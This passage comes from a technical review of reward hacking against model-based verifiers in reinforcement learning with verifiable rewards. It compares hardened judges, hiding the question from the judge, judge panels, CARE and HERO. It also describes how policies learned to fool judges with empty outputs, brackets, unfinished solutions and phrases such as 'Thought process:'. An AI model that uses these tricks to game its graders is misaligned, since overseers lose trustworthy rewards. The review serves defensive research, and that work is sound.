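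The small gap is good evidence that the policy did not hack the verifier during those 550 steps. GPT-4o is an imperfect oracle, since Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted some punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time. A trick that fooled both models would leave no gap, but it would also be unlikely to raise the AIME score, which rose from 6.9 to 21.7.

The evidence that the policy reasons better than the others is weaker. Its AIME score was 18.6 at step 300, fell to 16.2 at step 400, and peaked at the last measurement. The best run with the untuned verifier scored 20.4. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the lead, averaged over 32 attempts at each, is less than half a problem. The run also ended only about 100 steps after hacking began with R1-Distill-Verifier, so a longer run could still reveal a weakness.

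Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers based on these results, but the training evidence comes from one xVerify model in one run. Besides giving its verdict in a different form from R1-Distill-Verifier, xVerify has twice as many parameters, was trained on answers from many models to many kinds of question, and had some of its training labels corrected by people. Any of these differences could have made it harder to exploit. A cleaner test would be to fine-tune the same model twice on the same examples, once with written reasoning and once without, and then train a policy against each. Until someone does this, the evidence supports xVerify more clearly than it supports discriminative verifiers as a class.

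Other evidence favours written reasoning. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports that generative verifiers judged solutions more accurately than discriminative ones and improved more with size. In one experiment, using a generative verifier to choose among several Gemini 1.0 Pro solutions to each grade-school mathematics problem raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. This is consistent with the probe, because the verifier had no reference answer and had to check the mathematics itself, and written reasoning helps more with that than with comparing two answers. The verifier also only selected among finished solutions, so no policy was being trained to exploit it.

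The two papers also use "generative" differently. In *Generative Verifiers*, the term includes models that answer "yes" or "no" as their next word, without any reasoning. By that definition, xVerify would be generative too. The paper's accuracy results therefore can't show whether a verifier in RLVR should write out its reasoning.

### Conflicting results for General-Verifier

General-Verifier looked almost impossible to fool in one test but very easy in another. The table shows how often it accepted wrong or empty answers under different conditions.

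| Test | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| MATH, strings found by searching other models | 0.00% |
| MATH, ten simple strings | 0.00% |
| MATH, a blank answer | 66.8% |
| Multi-subject questions, average over ten simple strings | 4.6% |
| DeepScaleR, average over the 13 kinds in the probe | 7.7% |
| MATH, text written to imitate the verifier's own prompt | 32% |

Li, Wu and Liu measured both zeros, and Zhao and colleagues measured the 66.8%. Both teams used the same ten simple strings, so the choice of strings does not explain the difference. The zeros are even more surprising because Li, Wu and Liu counted a problem as a failure if any string succeeded.

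The more likely cause is how each team ran the verifier. Zhao and colleagues used General-Verifier's default prompt. Li, Wu and Liu read the verdict from the first word of the output and limited the output to five tokens, a few words at most. General-Verifier normally writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so their test may not capture the verdict it would give in training. Small differences in how the two teams handled a blank could also matter, but they would not explain why other strings that Zhao and colleagues found to work on the multi-subject questions had almost no effect in Li, Wu and Liu's test.

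Li, Wu and Liu were cautious about the low figures because they had found their strings by searching six general-purpose models and had never searched General-Verifier. As a check, they wrote ten strings that imitated the layout of its prompt. General-Verifier accepted at least one of them on 32% of the MATH problems, but on only 1% of easier grade-school problems.

They then used General-Verifier as the reward to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the 8,000 outputs in each were false positives. The policy produced solutions that broke off or never gave an answer, and General-Verifier made up an answer in its own reasoning and approved it, much as R1-Distill-Verifier did with the bracket. The researchers judged correctness by checking whether the output contained the reference answer. This crude method can misjudge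 individual outputs but is unlikely to misjudge half of them.

Huang and colleagues had seen no hacking with the same verifier, General-Verifier, on any of three datasets. Their policy had 7 billion parameters, and rules rewarded most of its correct answers before the verifier ran. The verifier also received only an extracted final answer, so it had no unfinished solution to complete.

The strength of the policy probably mattered as well. With another judge in the same set-up, only 15% to 19% of the small policy's outputs were correct. At those rates, 43% to 52% of groups of four would contain no correct rollout if every problem were equally hard, and the share is higher when difficulty varies. In those groups, an unfinished solution that General-Verifier approved had no correct answer to compete with. The hybrid results apply to a strong policy with rules in front of the verifier, so on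 their own they don't show that General-Verifier is safe in other set-ups.

### What accuracy on a fixed test predicts

Developers usually choose a verifier by its accuracy on a benchmark. Two benchmarks are named *VerifyBench*, so their published scores are easy to confuse. The one by Yan and colleagues (2025) tests judges that compare a response with a reference answer. It covers numbers, expressions, multiple-choice answers and short text, and has a harder companion, VerifyBench-Hard.

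*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a separate benchmark of 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered them all, and experts labelled 45% of its answers correct. The 9-billion-parameter xVerify had the highest overall accuracy in the main test, at 89.1%, with 96.5% in chemistry, 91.8% in physics and 89.2% in biology. If the overall figure weights the four subjects equally, xVerify's accuracy in mathematics was about 79%, far below the 95% that Chen and colleagues measured on their own data.

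The comparison between verifiers also depends on the test's design. Every model received xVerify's prompt and, in the main test, had to answer within eight tokens. This limit suits a discriminative verifier but cuts off a generative one before it reaches its verdict. Other settings allowed about 4,000 tokens. Across the benchmark, specialized verifiers were accurate but rejected too many unusual correct answers, while large general models accepted more of these answers but also more wrong ones.

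Huang and colleagues tested four models as a second stage after the same rules on DeepScaleR, so results on fixed tests can be compared with results in training. Precision and recall in the table are averages over four mathematics datasets and cover only the answers that the rules rejected.

| Second stage | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accepted in probe (%) | AIME 2024 | Hacking seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
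| Untuned 1.5B model | 68 | 49 | 12.3 | 20.4 | No |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 73 | 62 | 18.8 | 17.8 | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 90 | 86 | 7.7 | 18.4 | No |
| xVerify-3B | 90 | 78 | 0.4 | 21.7 | No |

A verifier's accuracy predicts very little about the trained policy's performance here. General-Verifier recovered far more correct answers than the untuned model, but the policy trained with it scored two points lower on AIME and no higher on average over the six mathematics benchmarks. One reason is that the rules had already accepted most correct answers. The complete pipeline's recall on DeepScaleR was 96.8% with the untuned model and 98.7% with General-Verifier, so a much better second stage changed the reward on only a small share of rollouts.

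Accuracy should matter more when a model is the only judge. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which training with a 4-billion-parameter verifier plateaued, with a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier. The larger model may have been harder to exploit as well as more accurate, so even this result doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

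The probe predicted hacking better than accuracy did in these four runs, since the policy hacked the verifier that accepted the most meaningless answers. But the untuned model caused no visible problems, while General-Verifier, which accepted fewer meaningless answers, led to collapse in all five of Li, Wu and Liu's runs. A probe score from a fixed list of answers has to be interpreted alongside the policy, the prompt and any checks that run before the verifier.

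## Verifiers trained to reject empty and nonsensical answers

Model-based verifiers sometimes accept responses with no content, and policies learn to produce them during training. The most direct remedy is to add such responses to the verifier's training data, labeled "wrong".

### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues began work on this defence after one of their training runs collapsed. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up answering nearly every question with the same short opening phrase, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved about 90% of its responses. The team then trained two verifiers, both called Master-RM, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

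The team started with the 160,000 graded responses used to train Multi-sub RM and added 20,000 that contained no solution. To make these, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions from the same data and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually restates the task. They labelled all of these sentences as wrong answers and fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. They then tested the verifiers on five sets of questions, using their ten contentless responses, none of which appeared among the added examples.

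| Verifier | Average accepted (%) | Highest for one response on one question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, untuned | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Multi-sub RM (7B, no added examples) | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8 | 5.4 |

The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B exaggerates the effect of the 20,000 added fragments. Master-RM-7B started from the 7-billion-parameter model, which accepted 12.6% of empty and nonsensical answers. Multi-sub RM, trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples, accepted 1.1%, so the fragments account for at most the last percentage point of the reduction. Nearly all of that came from NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, Multi-sub RM was already at 0.1% or below. The team trained no 32-billion-parameter version without the fragments,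 so their effect at that size is unknown.

A second test found even less difference between the two 7-billion-parameter verifiers. Li, Wu and Liu tried 416 short strings on both and counted the questions on which the verifier accepted at least one string. Multi-sub RM failed on 57 of 1,200 questions and Master-RM on 46. With another 421 strings, collected from different model families, the counts were 18 and 12. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

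Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary graded answers, even though the labels for those answers came from Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted two-thirds of the contentless responses. Its labels were probably good because it had mostly graded real attempts, which it judges well.

The added examples may still matter for training, because a policy can learn to give whichever empty response the verifier accepts most often. On problems the policy solves less than about one time in nine, a response accepted 11.5% of the time earns more reward on average than a real attempt. Lowering that rate to 2.9% makes the policy less likely to learn such a response.

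### Agreement with human graders

Adding 20,000 wrong answers could make a verifier too quick to reject. To check, five of the researchers graded 500 ordinary answers by hand, and they measured each model's agreement with the majority verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Master-RM-7B scored 0.90 and Multi-sub RM 0.91, so the added examples did no visible harm. On Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench, Master-RM-7B was half a point less accurate than Multi-sub RM, but it was about two points more accurate on the harder companion set.

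Kappa combines false positives and false negatives, so these scores don't give the verifier's recall. They are also a poor guide to how well it resists empty and nonsensical answers. Qwen2.5-72B was scored on the same answers as the verifier and had a kappa of 0.88.

All of these tests used fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating the collapsed run with Master-RM as the judge. This gap is common, as only seven of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning.

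### Hiding the question from the judge

The same paper includes a defence that needs no training, in which the judge sees the response and the reference answer but not the question. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared its own answer with the reference, ignoring the response. They suspected that other large models were doing the same. Hiding the question makes this harder.

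They tested two untuned models with the same ten contentless responses. The table gives the average percentage accepted.

| Question set | 72B, question shown | 72B, question hidden | 7B, question shown | 7B, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 87.6 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 6.1 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
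| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 2.3 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over the five sets fell from 12.6% to 1.9%, close to the 1.1% that Multi-sub RM reached after training on 160,000 examples. But one response still succeeded on 22% of MATH questions.

The 72-billion-parameter model did much better on mathematics but still accepted half of the contentless responses on NaturalReasoning. The model solving the question on its own can't fully explain this, unless the dataset's long reference answers reveal what the question asked.

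Some answers can't be graded without the question. If the reference is "B" and the response names a city, the judge needs the question to know which city is option B. If the reference is "180" and the response is "3 hours", the response is correct only if the question asked for minutes. In open-ended subjects, two descriptions may be equivalent only in the context of the question. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the question from the judge for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere. They measured only false positives, so it is unknown, even in mathematics, how many more correct answers the judge would reject with the question hidden.

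### A policy trained against a hardened judge

Li, Wu and Liu trained policies against a judge before and after hardening it, which the Master-RM work did not do. The judge, Qwen3-30B, gave one-word verdicts. They hardened it with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed.

The adapter was trained on 10,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. Each correct answer was the reference answer, usually with a casual lead-in such as "So we get". The wrong answers came in roughly equal numbers from three sources: strings known to fool judges, the same strings placed inside plausible solutions, and answers to other questions. The answers to other questions had the same lead-ins as the correct ones, so the judge could not learn to accept or reject an answer by its opening words.

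The researchers used the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy and GRPO settings as in the General-Verifier runs, all five of which had collapsed. With each judge, they did ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, again with 8,000 outputs per run. They called a run collapsed if it contained at least 200 false positives.

| Result | MATH, undefended | MATH, hardened | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
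| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs ending in very short outputs | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Approximate true accuracy (%) | 15.4 | 19.0 | 6.2 | 12.8 |

A few extreme runs inflate the undefended means. Of the three GSM8K runs that collapsed, one had 5,629 false positives and the others had 275 and 236. About 80% of the answers rewarded in those last two were correct. The medians better represent a typical run, and they were still about 76% lower on MATH and 80% lower on GSM8K in the hardened runs. When every undefended run is paired with every hardened run, the undefended run has more false positives in about 97% of pairs on MATH and 94% on GSM8K.

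The gain in accuracy is less certain. Accuracy was measured with the same crude check for the reference answer, which longer outputs are more likely to pass by chance. On MATH, outputs late in training averaged 85 words with the hardened judge and 34 with the undefended one, so length may explain part of the rise from 15.4% to 19.0%.

On GSM8K, the hardened runs produced slightly less text, so length can't explain the improvement there. But each run's false positives and precision imply that the undefended judge rewarded about 690 correct outputs per run and the hardened judge about 780, a gain of 13%, whereas the reported accuracy doubled. The accuracy figures may cover only part of training. The experiment gives strong evidence that hardening reduced hacking, but much weaker evidence that it made the policy better at mathematics.

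Outputs still became very short in three runs with hardened verifiers, two on MATH and one on GSM8K. The GSM8K run ended with empty outputs but had only 68 false positives, so the judge was not rewarding them, and hardening had left some other cause in place. When every rollout for a problem is empty and earns zero, GRPO has no signal to move the policy back to full answers.

The hardened judge's recall is also uncertain. It accepted 99.9% of correct answers in a fixed test, but these were reference answers with the same kind of lead-in as the training examples. Neither the test nor the adapter's training data included correct answers written in a different form from the reference, such as 45° for π/4.

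The results come from one very small policy and one judge. When Li, Wu and Liu trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on MATH with the undefended judge, three runs had between 96 and 191 false positives, so none met the definition of collapse. They did not repeat those runs with the hardened judge, so its value for a stronger policy is unmeasured.

### Would a rule against empty outputs have been enough?

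Across the 20 undefended runs, the judge rewarded 13,190 wrong outputs, of which 11,594 (88%) were empty. A single line of code could have rejected the empty outputs. If nothing else had changed, that would have cut the average number of false positives per run from 660 to about 80. The hardened judge averaged 34 per run.

That estimate is probably too favourable to the rule, because the policy would have learned from different rewards. The policy could easily have found other weaknesses in the undefended judge. A single ordinary word, with no unusual symbols to filter out, made the judge accept between 50% and 87% of wrong responses, depending on the dataset. In one MATH run that the researchers examined closely, the policy wrote repetitive nonsense just before it switched to empty outputs, and the judge rewarded both. Without a reward for empty outputs, the policy might have kept writing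 nonsense.

The rule also would not have stopped the short phrase in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, or the single brackets and long meaningless text in the run with R1-Distill-Verifier. A stricter rule could require a final answer that a program can read as a number or expression, but it would work only for questions whose answers are numbers or expressions.

The 88% figure also doesn't reflect a typical run, because one GSM8K run produced 43% of all the false positives. Li, Wu and Liu did not train a policy with the undefended judge and a rule that rejects empty outputs. Ten such runs would show how much the adapter contributed beyond what this much simpler rule could do. The rule is worth having anyway, because an empty output is never a correct answer to these problems.

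### Variety in the negative examples

The GRPO runs don't show which wrong examples a hardened judge needs. Li, Wu and Liu studied that separately with Omni-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter verifier built on Llama. They sorted 265 training strings into nine kinds by form, and two of these kinds made up 87% of the strings. They trained several adapters with the same procedure, changing only which strings appeared and how often, and tested each with 572 strings from other model families. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one test string succeeded.

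| Strings used as negative examples | Questions with a false positive (%) |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 30.4 |
| All 265, each equally often | 32.3 |
| All 265, each kind equally often | 10.0 |
| The 10 that fooled judges on the most questions | 98.2 |
| 10 covering all nine kinds | 4.0 |
| 50 spread over the kinds, but mostly from two | 99.9 |
| The 10 test responses of Zhao and colleagues | 15.0 |

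The variety of the strings mattered far more than their number. Ten strings that covered every kind worked better than all 265, while fifty strings left the judge much easier to fool than before because 41 of them came from just two kinds. With only five strings, false positives fell to 1.3%, but the judge also began to reject one correct answer in six.

Each selection was tested in only one training run, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The differences also depend on the judge. With Multi-sub RM, which is built on Qwen, every selection from 5 to 50 strings gave about 1% or less. With Qwen3-30B, weighting the strings equally worked as well as weighting the kinds equally. Master-RM, also built on Qwen, fits this pattern because it learned to reject blanks and punctuation from negative examples that were all opening sentences.

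A policy also may not find a weakness that a fixed set of test strings exposes. On 99% of questions, at least one of the 265 training strings fooled Omni-Judge, yet the 0.5-billion-parameter policy didn't collapse when it trained against the undefended version. The policy never wrote the strings that worked, and Omni-Judge rejected its empty and degenerate outputs. This run therefore couldn't test whether better variety protects a policy.

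Hardening left other weaknesses in place. The researchers collected 3,954 new strings and tried them on the judges they had already hardened. At least one string succeeded on 12% of questions with the best version of Omni-Judge, 9% with Multi-sub RM and 10% with Qwen3-30B, up from 0.4% for Qwen3-30B in the earlier test. Part of that rise is due to the larger number of attempts per question. The researchers also tested each hardened judge with text it had produced itself. This succeeded in 18 of 685 attempts against Multi-sub RM, but in none of 807 against Qwen3-30B and none of 50 against Omni-Judge.

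Hardening a verifier before training can cover only the kinds of empty or nonsensical answer that are already known. Repeating the hardening during the run is one way to deal with new kinds that the policy starts producing later.

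## Several verifiers judging the same answer

A wrong answer that fools one verifier may not fool another, so a developer can give the same answer to several verifiers and combine their verdicts. The panel can accept an answer when any member accepts it, when most members do, or only when all of them do. It can also weight the verdicts and accept when the total is high enough. The rule-then-model pipeline is an "any accepts" panel with two members.

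### Error rates with independent verifiers

Suppose each of three verifiers accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. A majority accepts a wrong answer when two or three members accept it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%

The same reasoning gives the other rates. The last column is the chance that the panel accepts at least one answer from a GRPO group of eight wrong answers.

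| Rule | False positives (%) | Recall (%) | J | Group with a false positive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 5 | 90.0 | 0.85 | 34 |
| Any accepts | 14.3 | 99.9 | 0.86 | 71 |
| Majority accepts | 0.7 | 97.2 | 0.96 | 6 |
| All must accept | 0.01 | 72.9 | 0.73 | 0.1 |

A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single verifier. Requiring a unanimous vote almost eliminates false positives but rejects 27% of correct answers. Its J is lower than a single verifier's, so the random-error model predicts slower learning.

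A weighted score helps when the members differ in reliability. If their errors are independent, the most accurate weights depend on each member's error rates. The total starts at the log odds that the policy's answer is correct. Each acceptance adds ln(recall / false-positive rate), and each rejection adds ln((1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)), which is negative. The panel accepts the answer if the final total is above zero.

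A rule-based checker with 86% recall and 0.1% false positives adds 6.8 to the total when it accepts an answer and subtracts 2.0 when it rejects one. A model with 90% recall and 5% false positives adds 2.9 or subtracts 2.3. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the total starts at zero and either verifier's acceptance outweighs the other's rejection, so the weighted vote gives the same verdicts as the rule-then-model pipeline. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, the total starts at −2.9. An answer that only the model accepts then has about a 12% chance of being correct, and the vote rejects it. The weighted vote is therefore stricter on hard problems, where false positives do the most harm.

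### What happens when the errors overlap

These rates are too low because verifiers share errors. Suppose 2% of wrong answers fool all three verifiers for the same reason, and their remaining errors are independent. Each verifier still accepts 5% of wrong answers, but the majority accepts 2.3% of them and the unanimous panel accepts 2.0%, about 160 times its earlier rate. Adding verifiers with the same weakness can't bring the rate below 2%.

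The 2% applies only at the start of training, and it rises if the policy learns the trick that fools all three. The panel's resistance therefore depends on how much its members' weaknesses overlap, which multiplying their error rates doesn't measure.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of contentless responses set a lower limit on how often some judges make the same mistake. On the AIME questions, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 82.3% and Llama-3-70B 91.1%. Their rejection rates add up to 39.6%, so all three must have accepted it on at least 60% of the questions. Even if a reward required all three to accept, a policy could learn to earn it on most of these questions by writing only that phrase.

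Omni-Judge accepted the same phrase on only 1.5% of those questions. If it replaced General-Verifier, the unanimous panel would accept the phrase at most 1.5% of the time, but a majority vote would still accept it on at least 73% of questions because the two large models would outvote Omni-Judge. To reject a trick answer, a unanimous panel needs only one member that resists it, while a majority vote among three needs two. This has to hold for every trick the policy might find. On MATH questions, the unanimous panel with Omni-Judge would accept a single colon as an answer at least 22% of the time.

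### Nine judges and two effective votes

How much do the errors of real judges overlap? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer for each pair. Kohli measured the correlation between the errors of every two judges and applied a standard formula from survey statistics:

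effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

where *k* is the number of judges. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.18 effective votes for nine judges. With that correlation, no number of judges could exceed about 2.6. The verifiers in the 2% example have the same correlation between their false positives, although Kohli's figure covers errors of every kind.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. The predicted accuracy for a majority of independent judges with the same error rates was 94%. On two similar datasets and a set of preference comparisons, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Finding the best judge requires correct labels, which a developer may not have.

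When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 0.02%. The error rate rose to 37% when the judges disagreed, so disagreement can still be a useful reason to withhold a verdict. More elaborate voting methods did little to help. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

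Choosing judges from different developers didn't solve the problem either. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too. Checking an answer against a reference is more definite, so the correlation could be different there. But the correlation was 0.44 on the preference comparisons, which had clearer labels.

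Newer models' errors are even more strongly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models were right on an average of 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

Weak judges can add independent errors to a panel, but they also make more errors. The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier models from different developers alone did better, at 93.3%. On a second dataset the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

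A low correlation doesn't guarantee safety in training. In the same study, errors confined to a small group of judges could make majority decisions less reliable even as the measured correlation fell. A policy could cause this by learning to fool two of three judges, and a measurement taken before training would not predict it.

### Modelling the shared causes of error

If judges agree partly for bad reasons, a better voting method might separate those reasons from the answer's quality. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that tested contentless responses) treats each judge's score as the result of several hidden factors. One is the answer's true quality, and the others are influences that several judges share, such as the answer's length.

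CARE estimates these factors from the scores alone. It splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix into two parts, S − L. S has few non-zero entries and describes direct links between pairs of judges, while L describes the effect of the hidden factors. One version, CARE-SVD, weights the judges by the strongest pattern in L. The other, CARE-Tensor, uses S to divide the judges into three groups whose scores should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It estimates the average scores for good and bad answers, with and without the shared influence, from how the three groups' scores vary together. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn a new answer's scores into a probability that the answer is good.

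The mathematics can't identify which hidden factor is quality. CARE normally assumes that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the judges' scores, which is reasonable for ordinary answers but risky during reinforcement learning. If half of the rollouts contain a phrase that most judges accept, the phrase could cause the strongest variation, and CARE could treat it as quality. The CARE paper allows for using a few answers with trusted labels, which can identify the right factor.

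The team tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. Six of the datasets required a yes-or-no verdict or a preference, and one of CARE's two versions had the highest accuracy on five of those. But CARE-SVD did worse than a simple majority vote on three of the six, so a developer would have to know which version to use.

They also tried six of the contentless responses on the panel. A simple majority vote accepted them 44% to 67% of the time. CARE-Tensor never accepted two of them, including "Thought process:", but accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time. At 50%, a contentless response earns more reward on average than a real attempt on any problem that the policy solves less than half the time.

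The choice of judges seems to matter more here than the method of combining them. Multi-sub RM alone accepted only 0.1% of such responses on questions from the same collection, though the prompts and scoring were different.

### Five votes from the same model

A developer can also ask one model for several verdicts and take the majority. This removes some of the randomness in the model's sampling but none of its fixed weaknesses. Voting makes a mistake rarer if the model makes it less than half the time, but more common if the model makes it more than half the time. For example, a majority of five votes accepts a particular wrong answer with probability 0.16 if the model accepts it with probability 0.3 on each vote, and with probability 0.84 if the model accepts it with probability 0.7.

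Zhao and colleagues compared a single direct verdict from the model with the majority of five verdicts it gave after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of times each method accepted the ten contentless responses.

| Question set | 72B, direct | 72B, five reasoned votes | 7B, direct | 7B, five reasoned votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 34.6 |
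| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 15.2 | 23.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 12.8 | 87.6 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 22.1 | 51.6 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0 | 38.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

With the larger judge, false positives fell on three datasets and rose on two. With the smaller judge, they rose on all five.

The test changed both the prompt and the number of votes, so most of these differences cannot be attributed to either change alone. The effects can be partly separated for the largest difference, a 75-point rise in the smaller model's acceptance of contentless responses on GSM8K. A majority of five needs three acceptances, so the acceptance rate of individual verdicts must be at least three-fifths of the majority's. The model's individual reasoned verdicts must therefore have accepted at least 53% of these responses, compared with 12.8% for its direct verdicts. Written reasoning accounts for at least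 40 points of the rise, and voting for at most 35. Reasoning may have raised acceptance because generative verifiers sometimes fill in a missing answer as they reason, as in the earlier examples.

These results provide little evidence about panels of different models, because different models share only some weaknesses, whereas five votes from one model share all of them.

### Panels as a training reward

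Researchers tried using panels to reduce reward hacking before RLVR became common, when most rewards came from models of human preference. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues combined several reward models, for example by using the lowest score any of them gave. Like a unanimity rule, this gives an answer a high reward only if every model scores it highly. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some errors.

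There is less evidence for using panels of judges in RLVR. Gupta and Joshi note that no one has tested CARE, or the voting methods from Kohli's study, in reinforcement learning. A useful experiment would train one policy against a single judge and another against a panel that must agree unanimously and whose members have different known weaknesses.

### HERO: a reward model within limits set by rules

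HERO combines two sources of reward and does have results from training. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give a rule-based checker priority over a reward model, which scores the quality of a response on a continuous scale. The rules first divide the rollouts for a problem into accepted and rejected ones. The reward model then ranks the rollouts within each set:

rejected by the rules: reward = −α + 2α × *s*

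accepted by the rules: reward = 1 − β + 2β × *s*

*s* = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score + ε)

The lowest and highest scores come from rollouts with the same verdict, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. With α and β both at 0.05, rejected rollouts receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model cannot raise a rejected rollout above an accepted one. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely.

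After a short round of supervised training, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on sets of 2,000 problems. Each set contained problems that the rules could grade easily, problems that they couldn't, or a mixture. The first three score columns are averages over four benchmarks with easily checked answers. The last three are averages over two benchmarks with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded.

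| Training problems | Rules, easy | Reward model, easy | HERO, easy | Rules, hard | Reward model, hard | HERO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison, beating the better of the two alternatives by 1.7 to 9.2 points. With a second policy, OctoThinker-8B, it led by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The reward model's scores on all four easy benchmarks are identical for the hard and mixed training sets, which may be a copying error.

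The limits on the reward model appear to matter. When the team added the rules' verdict and the reward model's score, the best of three weightings averaged 58.7 on the easy benchmarks, almost the same as with the rules alone. In a plain sum, a high enough score from the reward model can place a rejected answer above an accepted one. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference to HERO's results.

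HERO offers almost no protection when the rules accept a wrong answer. Suppose the rules accept one wrong answer in a group of eight rollouts and reject the other seven. The wrong answer earns 0.95 whatever score the reward model gives it, because there is no other accepted rollout to compare it with. If the scores of the other seven are evenly spaced, its advantage is about +2.63, compared with +2.65 under the rules alone. If the rules also accept some correct rollouts, the reward model can make the wrong answer's reward lower than theirs, but by no more than 0.1. HERO therefore depends on rules with very few false positives. On 750 responses that were hard to grade, the three rule-based checkers that the team tested accepted between 0% and 1.6% of wrong answers. The reward model accepted 18% to 46%, depending on the cut-off score.

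The reward model has much more influence when the rules reject the whole group. Binary rewards would then give no learning signal, but HERO still ranks the eight rollouts. The standard GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the narrow reward range. With evenly spaced scores, the top-ranked rollout gets an advantage of about +1.53 whether α is 0.05 or 0.5. If the reward model scores one rollout far above seven similar ones, its advantage approaches +2.65, the same as for an ordinary false positive. This large advantage helps when the top-ranked rollout is a correct answer in an unusual form. When all eight are wrong, training reinforces whichever wrong answer the reward model scores highest.

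Much of HERO's benefit seems to come from ranking rejected rollouts. When the reward model ranked only those, the policy averaged 61.4 on the easy benchmarks, close to the full method's 62.0. But a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's ranking. When the reward model was the only source of reward on hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. HERO's benchmark scores show no such collapse, perhaps because an answer the rules accept still gets a far higher reward than any they reject. That difference can't prevent exploitation on problems where the rules never accept an answer.

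## Verifiers that abstain or refer uncertain cases to a stronger check

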